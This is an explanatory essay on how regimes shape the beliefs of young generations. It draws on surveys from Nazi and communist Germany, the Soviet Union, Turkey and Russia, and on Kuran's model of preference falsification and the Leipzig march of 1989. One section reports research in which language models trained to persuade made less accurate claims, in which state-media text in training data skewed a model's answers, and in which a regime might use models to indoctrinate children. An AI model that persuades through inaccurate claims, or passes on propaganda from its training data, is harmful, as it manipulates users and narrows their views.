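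### What Nazi schooling left behind

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used Germany's general social surveys of 1996 and 2006, with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. About 4% of all respondents met this test, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s.

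After adjustment for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed anti-Semites. They were between six and 15 years old when the war ended. Age alone can't account for the difference, because people born in the 1920s were older but less likely to be committed anti-Semites. This is odd, since the 1920s group had spent more time under Nazi rule. That group was as prejudiced as expected on a broader measure of hostility, and its women were also as likely as expected to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that the most fanatical young men volunteered for units with very high casualties and did not live to answer a survey.

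The effect of growing up under the Nazis depended on what children's neighbours already thought. It was larger in towns where anti-Semitic parties had done well in elections between the 1890s and 1914. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no measurable difference. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations probably accounted for most of the effect, because they reached children everywhere. They infer this by elimination, without a comparison group of German children who avoided the schools, and the same children also lived through bombing and defeat.

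The views of the cohort schooled under the Nazis outlasted the regime by half a century, which is strong evidence that a state can have a lasting effect on what the young believe. But the regime was teaching a prejudice that part of the population already had, so in terms of the model, teachers and many neighbours were influencing children in the same direction. A regime whose founding creed is losing ground among parents is in a worse position, because its teachers have to work against the neighbours' influence.

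### The habits communism left

Communist states taught their creed for much longer. After Germany reunified in 1990, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was greater among older cohorts, who had lived under communism for longer.

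The survey behind these results asked who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups, including the unemployed, the sick and the old. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say it was mainly the state. The gap had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close completely in one to two generations.

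When the survey repeated the question in 2017, convergence had nearly stopped for most of the five groups. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, opinions on care for the sick would take about another century to converge. Forecasts from so slow a trend are unreliable, but the first forecast now looks optimistic. After 2002, opinions converged mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Even people born after reunification favoured the state more if their parents had lived in the East, wherever they lived now. Their families were passing on what the East German state had taught, as the model would predict.

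It is less clear that schools taught it. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, mentions the teaching of communist virtues in schools as one possible cause. People may also have got used to a state that provided jobs and pensions. Higher unemployment in the eastern states explains part of the gap, and some economists argue that the two parts of Germany already differed before 1945.

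In their 2017 book *Communism's Shadow*, the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared citizens of post-communist countries with people elsewhere. On average, people in post-communist countries were less supportive of democracy and markets and more supportive of state-provided welfare. The longer they had lived under communism, the stronger these attitudes were. Gender equality was the exception, although communist governments had preached it too.

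The years people spent under communism as adults mattered more than those they spent as children. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that schooling was responsible, or with the theory that values settle early. It fits better with adults learning from the institutions they lived in. A fixed-goal regime might find this encouraging, since it can go on influencing people after they leave school.

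People could hold these attitudes without believing in the regimes. An East German could want the state to pay for the sick and still be glad that the ruling party had gone. Schools and daily life may be better at teaching people to expect things from a state than at making them accept its right to rule, and some of a creed's assumptions can survive after it loses its legitimacy.

### Pious schools and patriotic students

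Turkey has used schooling both to promote religion and to curb it. In 1997 a secular establishment lengthened compulsory schooling from five years to eight, which closed the middle-school classes of the imam-hatip schools, state schools that combine religious training with ordinary subjects. The economists Resul Cesur and Naci Mocan found that women whom the reform kept in school were less likely to call themselves religious, cover their heads or vote for Islamic parties, but found no such effect among men. The reform both added years of schooling and removed religious classes, so either could be the cause.

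In 2012 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, said that his party wanted to raise a religious generation, and his government reopened the middle-school classes of Turkey's religious imam-hatip schools. Enrolment in these schools rose from roughly 65,000 when the party took office in 2002 to more than a million. Yet the polling company KONDA found that the share of people aged 15 to 29 who described themselves as religious conservatives fell from 28% in 2008 to 15% in 2018.

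These figures don't prove that the schools failed. Most young people went to other schools, and some may have rejected the label because they associated it with the government. The fall might also have been larger without the expansion. But the government controlled the curriculum and much of the media, and still did not get the generation it had said it wanted. In the model's terms, young people's families and neighbours were changing faster than the schools could offset.

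Young people can also become more supportive of a government. In early 2021 only about half of Russians aged 18 to 24 approved of President Vladimir Putin's performance, according to the Levada Center, an independent polling organisation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, approval rose in every age group, including the youngest. Among all adults it rose from 69% in January to 83% in March.

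Schools can't have caused this rise. The weekly patriotic lessons that Russia introduced in September 2022 came after it, and most people in that age group had already left school. It was a period effect, and perhaps partly an effect of fear, because new laws made it a crime to criticize the army. In spring 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub asked an online sample of Russians about the war. When asked directly, 68% said they supported it. When people stated only how many items on a list they agreed with, which hid their own opinion of the war, estimated support was 53%.

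Even the lower figure is a majority, so fear explains some of the support but probably not all of it. Young Russians have remained less enthusiastic about the war than their elders, but their change of view after 2022 is a reason not to assume that each cohort will be more distant from the regime than the last. A government can win back young people with a war, at least for a while, and possibly without teaching them its beliefs first.

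### What AI could add to the classroom

Teachers come from the same cohorts as a regime's other officials, and those who have stopped believing may hurry through the politics lesson or let the class see what they think of it. Tutoring software belongs to no cohort and, unlike a textbook, could answer each child's own objections.

Experiments with adults suggest that language models are good at political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a larger gain than from tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect on people's views remained a month later.

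People are harder to persuade about election candidates, because they already have firm opinions about them. Before the 2024 American presidential election, another team, including the psychologist David Rand, had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

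In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as paid canvassers. The donations show an effect on behaviour, where the Chinese textbooks had only mixed effects. But the study is a preprint, and giving money once is very different from living by a creed.

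A regime may influence what language models tell people even if it has never built one. In a 2025 paper on propaganda in language models, Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from China's state-coordinated media in a large public collection of training data. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. A language spoken mainly in one country with a controlled press is especially exposed, because much of the available training text gives the state's version of events. These findings do not show that readers believed the answers.

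Ideas can become entrenched without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a loop in which language models learn from what people write, people take up ideas from the models, and the next models learn from those people. The researchers reproduced the loop in simulations, then looked for signs of it in real conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after new versions came out, and stayed lower.

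The hypothesis predicts that pattern, but a new version may also attract different users with different tasks, so the records can't show whether the hypothesis is true. If the loop is real, it would favour the views the models expressed when it began. If a regime controlled the models, those views would be its founding rules. Under the cultural-transmission model, children who were not convinced at home would increasingly copy a source whose views never change, instead of a random adult whose views might have changed.

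No one knows whether children would be convinced. The persuasion experiments tested adults, who mostly talked with a model once about one issue, and a month is a short follow-up compared with the half-century in the German surveys. Opinions on a policy are also easier to change than values formed while growing up. Children who were ten when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are about fourteen now, and it will be decades before anyone can compare their cohort with its parents at the same age.

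## Did later Soviet and East European generations stop believing?

In Stalin's Soviet Union, young people seem to have believed more than their elders. In the early 1950s, a Harvard University team led by Clyde Kluckhohn, Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer questioned Soviet citizens who had ended the Second World War in camps in Western-occupied Europe and refused to go home. Almost 3,000 of them filled in a long questionnaire for what became known as the Harvard Project, and some also told interviewers their life stories. The refugees had plenty of criticism, as one would expect, but the young and educated were less hostile than the old and unschooled.

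The older refugees remembered Russia before 1917 and had suffered in the upheavals of the 1920s and 1930s. The younger ones could not compare Stalin's Russia with an earlier one, and many had gained schooling and quick promotion under him. Most of those born after the revolution said that in 1940 they had not wanted to leave. Many changed their minds during the war, when they saw how much better people lived abroad. Their support depended on what the system gave them, so it was less secure than belief in the ideology would have been.

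Thirty years later the pattern had reversed. *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar 1984) presented the first results of the Soviet Interview Project, which interviewed 2,793 people who had arrived in the United States between 1979 and 1982. The young and educated were now the most critical of the system, even though they admitted getting more than their share of its material benefits.

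The Harvard Project refugees who were under 35 were born after about 1915. In the later sample, people born between 1916 and 1925 were in their late fifties and sixties, and they still supported state control of the economy as much as anyone did. The young believers of Stalin's time may therefore have kept their views while later cohorts never acquired them. This pattern fits a cohort effect, but the two groups of emigrants differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

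### What the emigrants would have kept

Brian Silver, a political scientist on the project, asked how far people supported six established Soviet practices. For each one, respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from the Soviet practice to its opposite. Interviewers told them to answer as they would have in their last normal years at home, before plans to emigrate disrupted their lives. The table gives the share who chose each end of the scale.

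| Soviet practice | Strongest support | Strongest opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Free medical care from the state | 52% | 7% |
| State ownership of heavy industry | 38% | 20% |
| Society's rights come before those of the accused | 17% | 25% |
| Workers may not strike | 11% | 43% |
| State control of farming | 10% | 59% |
| Residence permits for living in large cities | 8% | 76% |

The emigrants wanted the state to run hospitals and steelworks but not farms, and they wanted it to stop telling people where to live. The Harvard Project's refugees had also favored state ownership much more in industry than in farming. When interviewers asked what a new government should keep, the two most common answers in both groups were education and health care. This agreement is striking because most of the refugees were Russians and Ukrainians who had last lived under Stalin, while most of the later emigrants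 were Jews from Soviet cities under Brezhnev.

Even among emigrants who said that the United States could learn nothing from the Soviet Union, 48% gave free medical care their strongest support.

Support was lower among people with more education. Silver averaged the answers on medicine, industry and farming into one score, from 1 for fully private to 7 for fully state-run. People who had not finished secondary school averaged 4.75, and those with postgraduate training averaged 3.62. Scores fell as education rose in every cohort, including people near retirement, and the drop began well below university level.

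The people who had spent longest in the regime's schools were the least attached to its way of running things. Many Western scholars had expected the opposite. Merle Fainsod, an American authority on Soviet government, had written that each new generation offered the rulers a fresh opportunity to rebuild their support. The link between schooling and disaffection does not prove that one caused the other. Silver found it difficult to separate education from whatever else goes with it, and educated people also had better access to foreign news.

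### Generation or stagnation?

The Soviet economy slowed in the 1970s, so the young may simply have been reacting to bad times. Silver tested this by comparing people with the same level of education and equal satisfaction with their housing, medical care, standard of living and the goods in the shops. The difference between cohorts on state control of the economy then shrank to a size that chance could explain. Education and year of birth together accounted for 5.5% of the variation in scores on state control, and adding satisfaction raised the figure to 18.8%.

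Satisfaction, however, explained little of the variation in answers about strikes, residence permits and the accused, and the cohorts still differed after he controlled for it. People born between 1946 and 1960 scored about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than those born before 1916, which means they leaned further towards individual rights. Most of that difference had already appeared among people born between 1916 and 1925.

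A half-point difference is small, and one survey cannot separate a cohort effect from a life-cycle effect, as Silver acknowledged. Still, the results suggest that disappointed consumers of any age might turn against the planned economy, while the preference for individual rights was more plausibly generational. Better shops might have restored support for planning, but probably not for residence permits.

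Donna Bahry, another political scientist on the project, found better evidence against the life-cycle explanation by looking at whether emigrants had taken part in strikes, protests or unapproved discussion groups. If caution simply came with age, the oldest should have been the least likely to have done so. Once she had allowed for education and other differences, the most cautious were instead those born between 1910 and 1918, who had come of age around Stalin's purges and were still avoiding risk forty years later. Marriage and children made no measurable difference. The most unconventional were people born after 1940 who had been to university.

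Generations also judged the same economy by different standards. Older emigrants thought Stalin's period was the worst and younger ones chose Brezhnev's, though both groups liked Khrushchev's best. More than half of those born after 1940 thought inequality had peaked under Brezhnev, compared with about a third of the oldest. An older worker in a poorly stocked shop in 1978 could remember hunger, but someone born in 1950 could not, and a school history course that played down the terror gave them little reason to be grateful for its end. The economic slowdown was a period effect, but it lost the regime more support among people who had nothing worse to remember.

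This fits Inglehart's theory that people who grow up secure stop giving security priority. But the theory also holds that they turn away from material concerns, and the young emigrants were discontented about material things too.

### Can people who left speak for those who stayed?

More than 90% of the later emigrants were Jews or had Jewish spouses, because family ties to Israel offered the best chance of an exit visa. Most came from big cities and were better educated than the average citizen. The project's published data record, *Soviet Interview Project, 1979-1985* (Millar, Anderson and colleagues, 1992), claims only that the emigrants can represent adults of European background in large and medium-sized cities. That excludes the villages and nearly all of Central Asia.

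Most of these emigrants had not been dissidents, however. Fewer than 2% had joined a protest or a strike. Asked why they had left, 48% mentioned family or friends, 46% religion or ethnicity, 43% politics and 27% economic reasons, and many gave more than one answer. Over two-thirds said they had been satisfied with their housing, jobs and standard of living, though fewer than a quarter said they had been satisfied with the goods in the shops.

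The researchers could check some answers against outside figures. The emigrants reported 13.5 square metres of housing per person, compared with an official urban average of 12.9. Their rates of membership in the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, were close to those Soviet sociologists had found among factory workers. Bahry also compared emigrants who felt strongly Jewish with those who did not. The two groups differed over ethnic discrimination but hardly at all over private farming or public medicine.

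Silver concluded that the percentages should not be applied to the Soviet population, but that the relationships, such as the one between education and support, were probably in the right direction. This is reasonable for education but less certain for generations, because young and old had left for different reasons. About 54% of those born in the 1950s gave a political reason, compared with 23% of those born between 1911 and 1915, three-quarters of whom mentioned family. Many of the old had followed their children, while the young had more often chosen to go. If discontented young people were especially likely to leave, the sample would exaggerate the gap between the generations even if every answer was honest. Silver's equations do not adjust for who made the decision to emigrate. Bahry did make this adjustment, and her main findings held.

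Later surveys inside Russia support the emigrants' ranking of the parts of the Soviet system. In June 1992, after the Communist Party had lost power and people could speak freely, a survey for the United States Information Agency found that 82% of respondents wanted heavy industry to stay mainly or wholly in state hands. Only about a third wanted the same for farming.

### What East Germany's rulers knew

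East Germany had better evidence than any emigrant survey could provide, but its rulers kept it secret. From 1966 the Central Institute for Youth Research (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung) in Leipzig studied young people. In 1968 it began a study in repeated waves that covered, among other things, how often they listened to West German radio and watched West German television. Its reports went to officials, including the leaders of the Free German Youth (FDJ), the state youth organisation. Walter Friedrich, the institute's director, was able to publish the main series in 1990.

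Researchers asked apprentices, mostly in their late teens, how far they identified with the German Democratic Republic (GDR), as East Germany called itself.

| Survey | Strongly | With reservations | Hardly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 1975 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| 1979 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 1983 | 46% | 45% | 9% |
| 1985 | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| 1986 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| May 1988 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
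| October 1988 | 18% | 54% | 28% |

Apprentices' attachment rose in the early 1970s, when the new party leader, Erich Honecker, promised more housing and consumer goods. It fell by 1979, recovered, and then collapsed. Each survey reached a new group of apprentices, so a steady generational loss of faith would have produced a steady fall. The apprentices of 1985 and late 1988 were born about three years apart and had gone through much the same schools, so a change of generation can't explain the 33-point drop between them. Young workers, who were a little older, became less attached in the same period, which also suggests a period effect.

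The most likely cause was a change in Soviet policy. From 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev encouraged criticism and reform, but Honecker's government refused to follow. For decades young East Germans had learned that the Soviet Union was a model for their own future, and now their leaders rejected its example. Shortages and seeing Western life on television must have contributed too, but neither was new in 1986.

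Attachment to Marxism-Leninism, the official creed, began to fall a decade before attachment to the state collapsed. In 1975, 46% of apprentices identified strongly with the creed. By the end of the 1970s about a third did, and by 1989 only 9%. The decline was well under way in the first half of the 1980s, while attachment to the state was recovering, so for years many young people moved away from the creed without rejecting the country. This loss looks more generational than the loss of attachment to the state, since it was slower and good years did not reverse it, but surveys of teenagers can't show what happened to their parents' beliefs.

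People filled in the questionnaires anonymously, but they did so for a state institute, often in a group at work or school. Anyone who shaded an answer presumably did so in the regime's favour, so the true figures were probably lower. Part of the fall after 1986 may also have come from people answering more candidly. The questions became bolder too. The record of the Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung's *Attitude of Young People to Social Questions and the FDJ 1989* lists items on whether the Berlin Wall was necessary and on ties to the ruling party and to West Germany.

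The leadership could learn little about young people's beliefs from their outward conformity. According to the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a public body for civic education, the FDJ had about 2.3 million members in the GDR's fortieth year, almost 80% of those aged 14 to 25. Smiling young people paraded past Honecker that spring, about half a year after the survey in which only 18% of apprentices had identified strongly with the state.

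Although their reports were secret, the researchers still wrote in the official style. The Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung's *Parlamentsstudie 1980* (1980) opens by stating that the overwhelming majority of young people prove their loyalty in thought and deed. Förster (1985) wrote in the half-yearly report *Halbjahresbericht I/85* that young workers were highly active in politics and that nearly all young party members meant to act in the spirit of Marxism-Leninism. The less welcome numbers came after such statements.

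Blunter warnings came very late. In *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR*, three FDJ leaders, Aurich, Poßner and Schulz (1989), assessed young people's political mood for the Politburo, the party's top committee, drawing on the institute's surveys and hundreds of conversations. They gave their draft to Egon Krenz, a Politburo member, on 3 October 1989, five weeks before the Wall opened.

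Belief may have been weaker in Poland to begin with. In 1958 the sociologist Stefan Nowak surveyed students in Warsaw. Although they had done most of their schooling under Stalinist rule, only about one in eight called themselves Marxists. But roughly two-thirds wanted the world to move towards some form of socialism. Like the Soviet emigrants, they accepted much of the social programme and little of the doctrine.

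### A language nobody could change

Surveys of this kind treat belief as a matter of degree. Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who grew up in Leningrad, thinks this misses how people lived with the official ideology. His 2005 book, *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*, is about what he calls the last Soviet generation, people who came of age between the 1970s and the mid-1980s. Most of them never expected the Soviet Union to end, but found they were somehow prepared when it did.

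Yurchak's explanation begins with the official language. While Stalin lived, he could decide whether a phrase was correct, and he edited texts and settled scholarly disputes himself. After his death nobody had that authority, so party writers protected themselves by copying earlier texts, and editors removed anything that sounded personal. By the 1970s speeches and editorials were made of long, interchangeable passages, which lower officials copied from older speeches. Yurchak calls this process hypernormalisation.

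It resembles what happens to any creed that a regime does not allow anyone to change. Someone has to restate the creed for each new occasion, and if nobody may reinterpret it, the safest way to restate it is to copy earlier wording.

Yurchak argues that once the form was frozen, what people did with it changed. He borrows the English philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between utterances that describe the world and utterances that do something in it, as "I do" does at a wedding. When the chair of a Komsomol meeting asked who was in favour of a resolution, everyone raised a hand, though few had followed the text. Raising a hand confirmed that one was a normal member of the group, rather than expressing an opinion about the resolution. It also allowed the meeting to end and left people free to get on with things they cared about. Yurchak calls this a performative shift, in which performing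 the ritual came to matter more than what the words meant.

People could then give Soviet institutions their own meanings. Yurchak describes Komsomol organisers who distinguished empty paperwork from what they called "work with meaning", such as helping young colleagues or arranging trips and concerts. Some loved Western rock, used their positions to arrange for it to be played, and saw no contradiction between this and being good Soviet people. He describes others as living both inside and outside the system. An educated person, for example, might take a job tending a boiler because it left long hours for reading. People in these circles found both eager activists and dissidents odd, because both took the slogans literally.

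Many of the people Yurchak describes ignored Soviet slogans but valued equality, education, friendship and unselfish work, and had learned these values partly from the Soviet order. He objects to the simpler account, in which people stopped believing and lied in public until they no longer had to, because it assumes a true private self behind a false public one.

Some of the survey evidence supports him. Among the Soviet emigrants, those who came of age after the war were about twice as likely as their elders both to belong to official organisations and to have taken part in unofficial study groups, strikes or protests. People who simply despised the system would be expected to avoid its meetings where they could. Some of those who attended official bodies also thought they had influence there. About 65% of those who went regularly to parents' committees thought that members like themselves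 could influence what the committee did, compared with 31% of regular attenders in trade unions. Silver found that former Komsomol activists were less favourable to state control of the economy than other emigrants, at 3.1 against 3.9 on his scale. The comparison does not allow for the activists' age or education, but it shows that activism was a poor guide to agreement with the official ideology.

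The East German figures fit Yurchak's account until about 1986. Up to then, 90% or more of apprentices identified with the state, either strongly or with reservations, while belief in the official ideology declined. "With reservations" fairly describes many of the people in his book, but a survey can't show much more about them.

His evidence also has limits. He relied on diaries and letters from the period, but also on interviews from the 1990s, when people were trying to make sense of their former lives in a country that no longer existed. Many of them were educated Leningraders, who may have been unusually detached. Factory workers in the Urals, for example, may have had fewer ways to make official meetings interesting. Among the emigrants, 55% of those from Leningrad said that they had always voted in Soviet elections, compared with 77% of those from outside the three biggest cities.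 Part of that difference may be because a larger share of the Leningraders were political refugees.

The account also does not explain fear or outright disbelief well. The emigrants who came of age during the purges avoided risk for the rest of their lives, and it is hard to see their raised hands as a way of making room for other interests. In East Germany, 28% of apprentices identified with the state hardly or not at all by October 1988, and they seem simply to have rejected it. Probably both accounts describe real people, and the proportions changed. Before 1986, indifference to the doctrine was probably much more common than rejection of the state. Rejection then spread quickly among people who already cared little for the doctrine.

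Some people rejected the state without giving up on socialism. Förster (2006), in *Warum viele junge Ostdeutsche den Kapitalismus wieder loswerden wollen* ("Why many young East Germans want to get rid of capitalism again"), reported on a group of East Germans whom researchers had followed from 1987, when they were about 14, until they were 32.

In Yurchak's view, Gorbachev started the change in the Soviet Union without being forced to by a cohort of unbelievers. When he called for open discussion, officials and journalists began to ask in public what the familiar phrases meant and whether they were true. The old language could not survive these questions, because it had worked only as long as nobody had to answer them. Readers queued for newspapers they had ignored for years. Gorbachev was born in 1931 and had joined the party as a student under Stalin. Silver's data on emigrants placed his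 cohort among the firmer supporters of state control.

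## Why did hidden disbelief bring down regimes in 1989 but not everywhere?

In early 1990 a West German polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and another 18% had expected it, but not so fast. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, although many of them had marched in it.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why the revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. His explanation rests on preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold because honesty is risky. East Europeans who disliked their governments kept quiet, so each of them saw a country that seemed full of supporters. The governments also hid what they knew about public opinion. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on the subject carried a reminder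 to researchers not to share it, even with friends.

### Ten people and a protest

Kuran built on the sociologist Granovetter's (1978) explanation of riots, in which everyone has a threshold, the share of the group that must join before they will. Thresholds range from 0%, for people who will riot alone, to 100%, for people who will never join.

Kuran's example has ten people, whose thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the group. The first person protests alone, so 10% of the group is protesting. The second needs to see 20% and stays at home, and so does everyone else.

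If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, perhaps because a policeman has hit her son, she joins the first protester and brings the protest to 20%. That is enough for the third person, who brings it to 30%, and the fourth then joins too. The protest keeps growing until the ninth person, who needed to see 80%, brings it to 90%, and only the tenth stays at home.

The table compares Kuran's two groups with two other imaginary ones.

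| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Average | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 53 | 2 |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 18 | 1 |

The last group is by far the most willing to protest, but a government that counted protesters could not tell it from the first. If one more person protested, everyone else in the group would follow. A regime could therefore lose support with each new cohort for decades without one more person protesting, and then lose control of the streets within weeks.

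In *Sparks and prairie fires*, an earlier version of the model, Kuran (1989) derived these thresholds from two considerations. People gain or lose by being known to support one side, and they gain more when that side is larger. They also suffer when they hide what they think. How much they would benefit from a new government doesn't affect their thresholds, because one person's choice hardly affects the outcome.

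A simple version shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose the reward for supporting either side equals that side's share of the population, from 0 to 1, and being fully honest is worth *h* on the same scale. Let *x* run from 0 for people who privately back the government to 1 for people who privately back the opposition. Then

threshold = ½ + (*h* ÷ 2) × (1 − 2*x*)

If people value honesty at *h* = 0.5, the government's convinced supporters change sides only when 75% of the population is protesting. Undecided people do so at 50%, and convinced opponents at 25%. A country made up entirely of convinced opponents would stay silent, because none of them would go first. A person will protest alone only if they value honesty at least as much as the whole social reward (*h* ≥ 1), as dissidents do. A harsher penalty for dissent would raise everyone's threshold, including dissidents'.

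Kuran's model can explain a regime's collapse even if most citizens did not secretly oppose it. The Komsomol members Yurchak describes, who raised their hands for resolutions they did not care about, resemble the model's undecided people, who would protest once half the country did.

### Why the model gives no dates

Kuran's first cases were the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. The Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even leaders who had wanted them for years. Kuran recounts that Lenin told Swiss listeners early in 1917 that people of his age would die before the revolution came. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. The CIA had judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he left the country for good.

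The 1989 paper came out that April, but readers could not have used it to predict the events of that autumn, because people hide their thresholds and may not know them until the moment comes. Their later accounts are also unreliable, because those who changed sides late have reason to say they had always been opposed. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It collapsed seven years after that date, but not through the war with China that he had expected.

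The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome. If a regime falls, people's thresholds must have been close enough together, and if it survives, there must have been a break in the sequence. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that applied related models to booing audiences, crime sprees and failed share offerings, as well as to the protests in East Germany. In *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, Slee (2012) described, with the Arab uprisings of 2011 in mind, how one spark can die out while an identical one starts a prairie fire. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes an attempt to test Kuran's account with computer simulations, which required a more precise model than his. Simulations can show that the mechanism works as described, but not that it operated in Leipzig.

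The model also treats private opinions as fixed, but in East Germany they were changing fast, as the collapse in apprentices' attachment to the state after 1986 shows. Some of the disbelief that came into the open in 1989 was therefore recent, not hidden for decades.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

People in Leipzig met on Mondays in the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church, to pray for peace, and in September 1989 growing numbers marched afterwards. The church as a whole did not back the marchers, and according to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*, only six of the city's fifty Protestant priests were activists. But because the day and place were fixed, anyone could turn up without joining an organisation and see how many others had come.

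The march planned for 9 October came two days after the state's fortieth anniversary, when people had protested in many towns. The government wanted to end the Leipzig marches for good and openly threatened to use firearms, according to *October 9, 1989*, an account by the city's Museum in der Runden Ecke. Hospitals cleared entire wards and stocked extra blood (Chronik der Wende, *The Fall of the Wall*). *9 October in Leipzig* describes rumours of tanks and of an order to shoot, and warnings at work and school to keep away from the centre. These threats should have raised people's thresholds for joining, but at least 70,000 marched in a city of about half a million, including thousands who had travelled there.

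That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur called three senior local Communists to his home, along with a church official and a writer. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Masur told them the country could slide into civil war if armed police fired into a crowd, and that the officials had no answer. By half past four they had agreed on a statement calling for calm and promising dialogue. Leipzig radio broadcast it, and clergy announced it in the churches. Civil rights activists had also issued 30,000 leaflets asking protesters and security forces to avoid violence, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke.

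About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, some of them at the central station, ready to break up the march. At around 6.35 pm the police chief proposed a retreat, and the forces let the marchers pass. Supporters of Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, later credited him with preventing bloodshed, but by most accounts his call from Berlin reached Leipzig after the police had pulled back.

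The crowd in Leipzig outnumbered the security forces by almost nine to one, but that can't fully explain why the police held back, because armed men have often fired on larger crowds. The German broadcaster DW contrasts their restraint with the response to East Germany's uprising of 1953 and to the protests in Beijing four months earlier. One likely reason for the restraint is that nobody in Berlin had given a clear order to fire, so any local official who gave one would have had to answer for the dead. Three of those officials had also just signed a promise of dialogue.

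West German television showed the march, and DW says the coverage encouraged more East Germans to protest. In Kuran's terms, people who had been guessing how many others would protest could now see how many did. Honecker lost his post on 18 October. Up to half a million people marched on 6 November, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *November 6, 1989*. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

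The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* gives more credit to organisers, marches in Hungary and the election victory of the Polish trade union Solidarity earlier that year. This is compatible with Kuran's model, since organisers and foreign examples can both lower thresholds. Kuran's *Now out of Never* stresses that each success emboldened people in the next country, and that each revolution took less time than the one before.

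### Moscow keeps its soldiers in barracks

For forty years the East European governments had relied on the Soviet army as well as their own police. Soviet tanks had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, the Hungarian revolution of 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968. In 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in East Germany.

Gorbachev withdrew the guarantee of Soviet military support for Eastern Europe's communist regimes in stages. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation had the right to choose its own system and announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In July 1989 he ruled out force between allies in a speech in Strasbourg. That summer a Solidarity adviser became Poland's prime minister, and Moscow did not intervene. When protesters marched in Leipzig, the Soviet soldiers stayed in their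 barracks.

There are many rival explanations of 1989. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reform communists who opened the border. But the withdrawal of Soviet backing affected all the Soviet Union's allies in the region, and the opening of one border cannot by itself explain a change that broad. Kuran thought the withdrawal might not have lasted if events had moved more slowly, because Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army.

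Even without Soviet tanks, the East European leaders had their own police and armies. Moscow's decision not to intervene doesn't explain why most of them used these forces so little.

### Rulers who stopped believing

The political scientist Giuseppe Di Palma argued in 1991 that communist rulers had never depended mainly on their subjects' approval. They justified their power to themselves and their officials with a theory of history, in which the party understood where the world was heading and had the task of taking it there. Di Palma called this legitimation from the top. According to the theory, socialism would outperform capitalism, but by the 1980s the officials who read the economic reports knew that it had not. In his account, once the theory was indefensible, the rulers could no longer convince themselves that they were justified in shooting people.

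The argument that rulers must believe in their own right to command resembles Weber's claim that their staff must believe in it. It fits Leipzig well, where three party officials could not answer a conductor's objection to using force.

The evidence that officials had stopped believing is weaker than the argument that their disbelief brought down the regimes. Nobody surveyed the Politburos, and officials who later said they had long had doubts had an interest in saying so. Kuran also described preference falsification in the opposite direction, in which officials who still supported the old order hid their support once the opposition looked likely to win. An official who gave way because he had stopped believing would have acted the same as one who expected to lose or feared a later trial.

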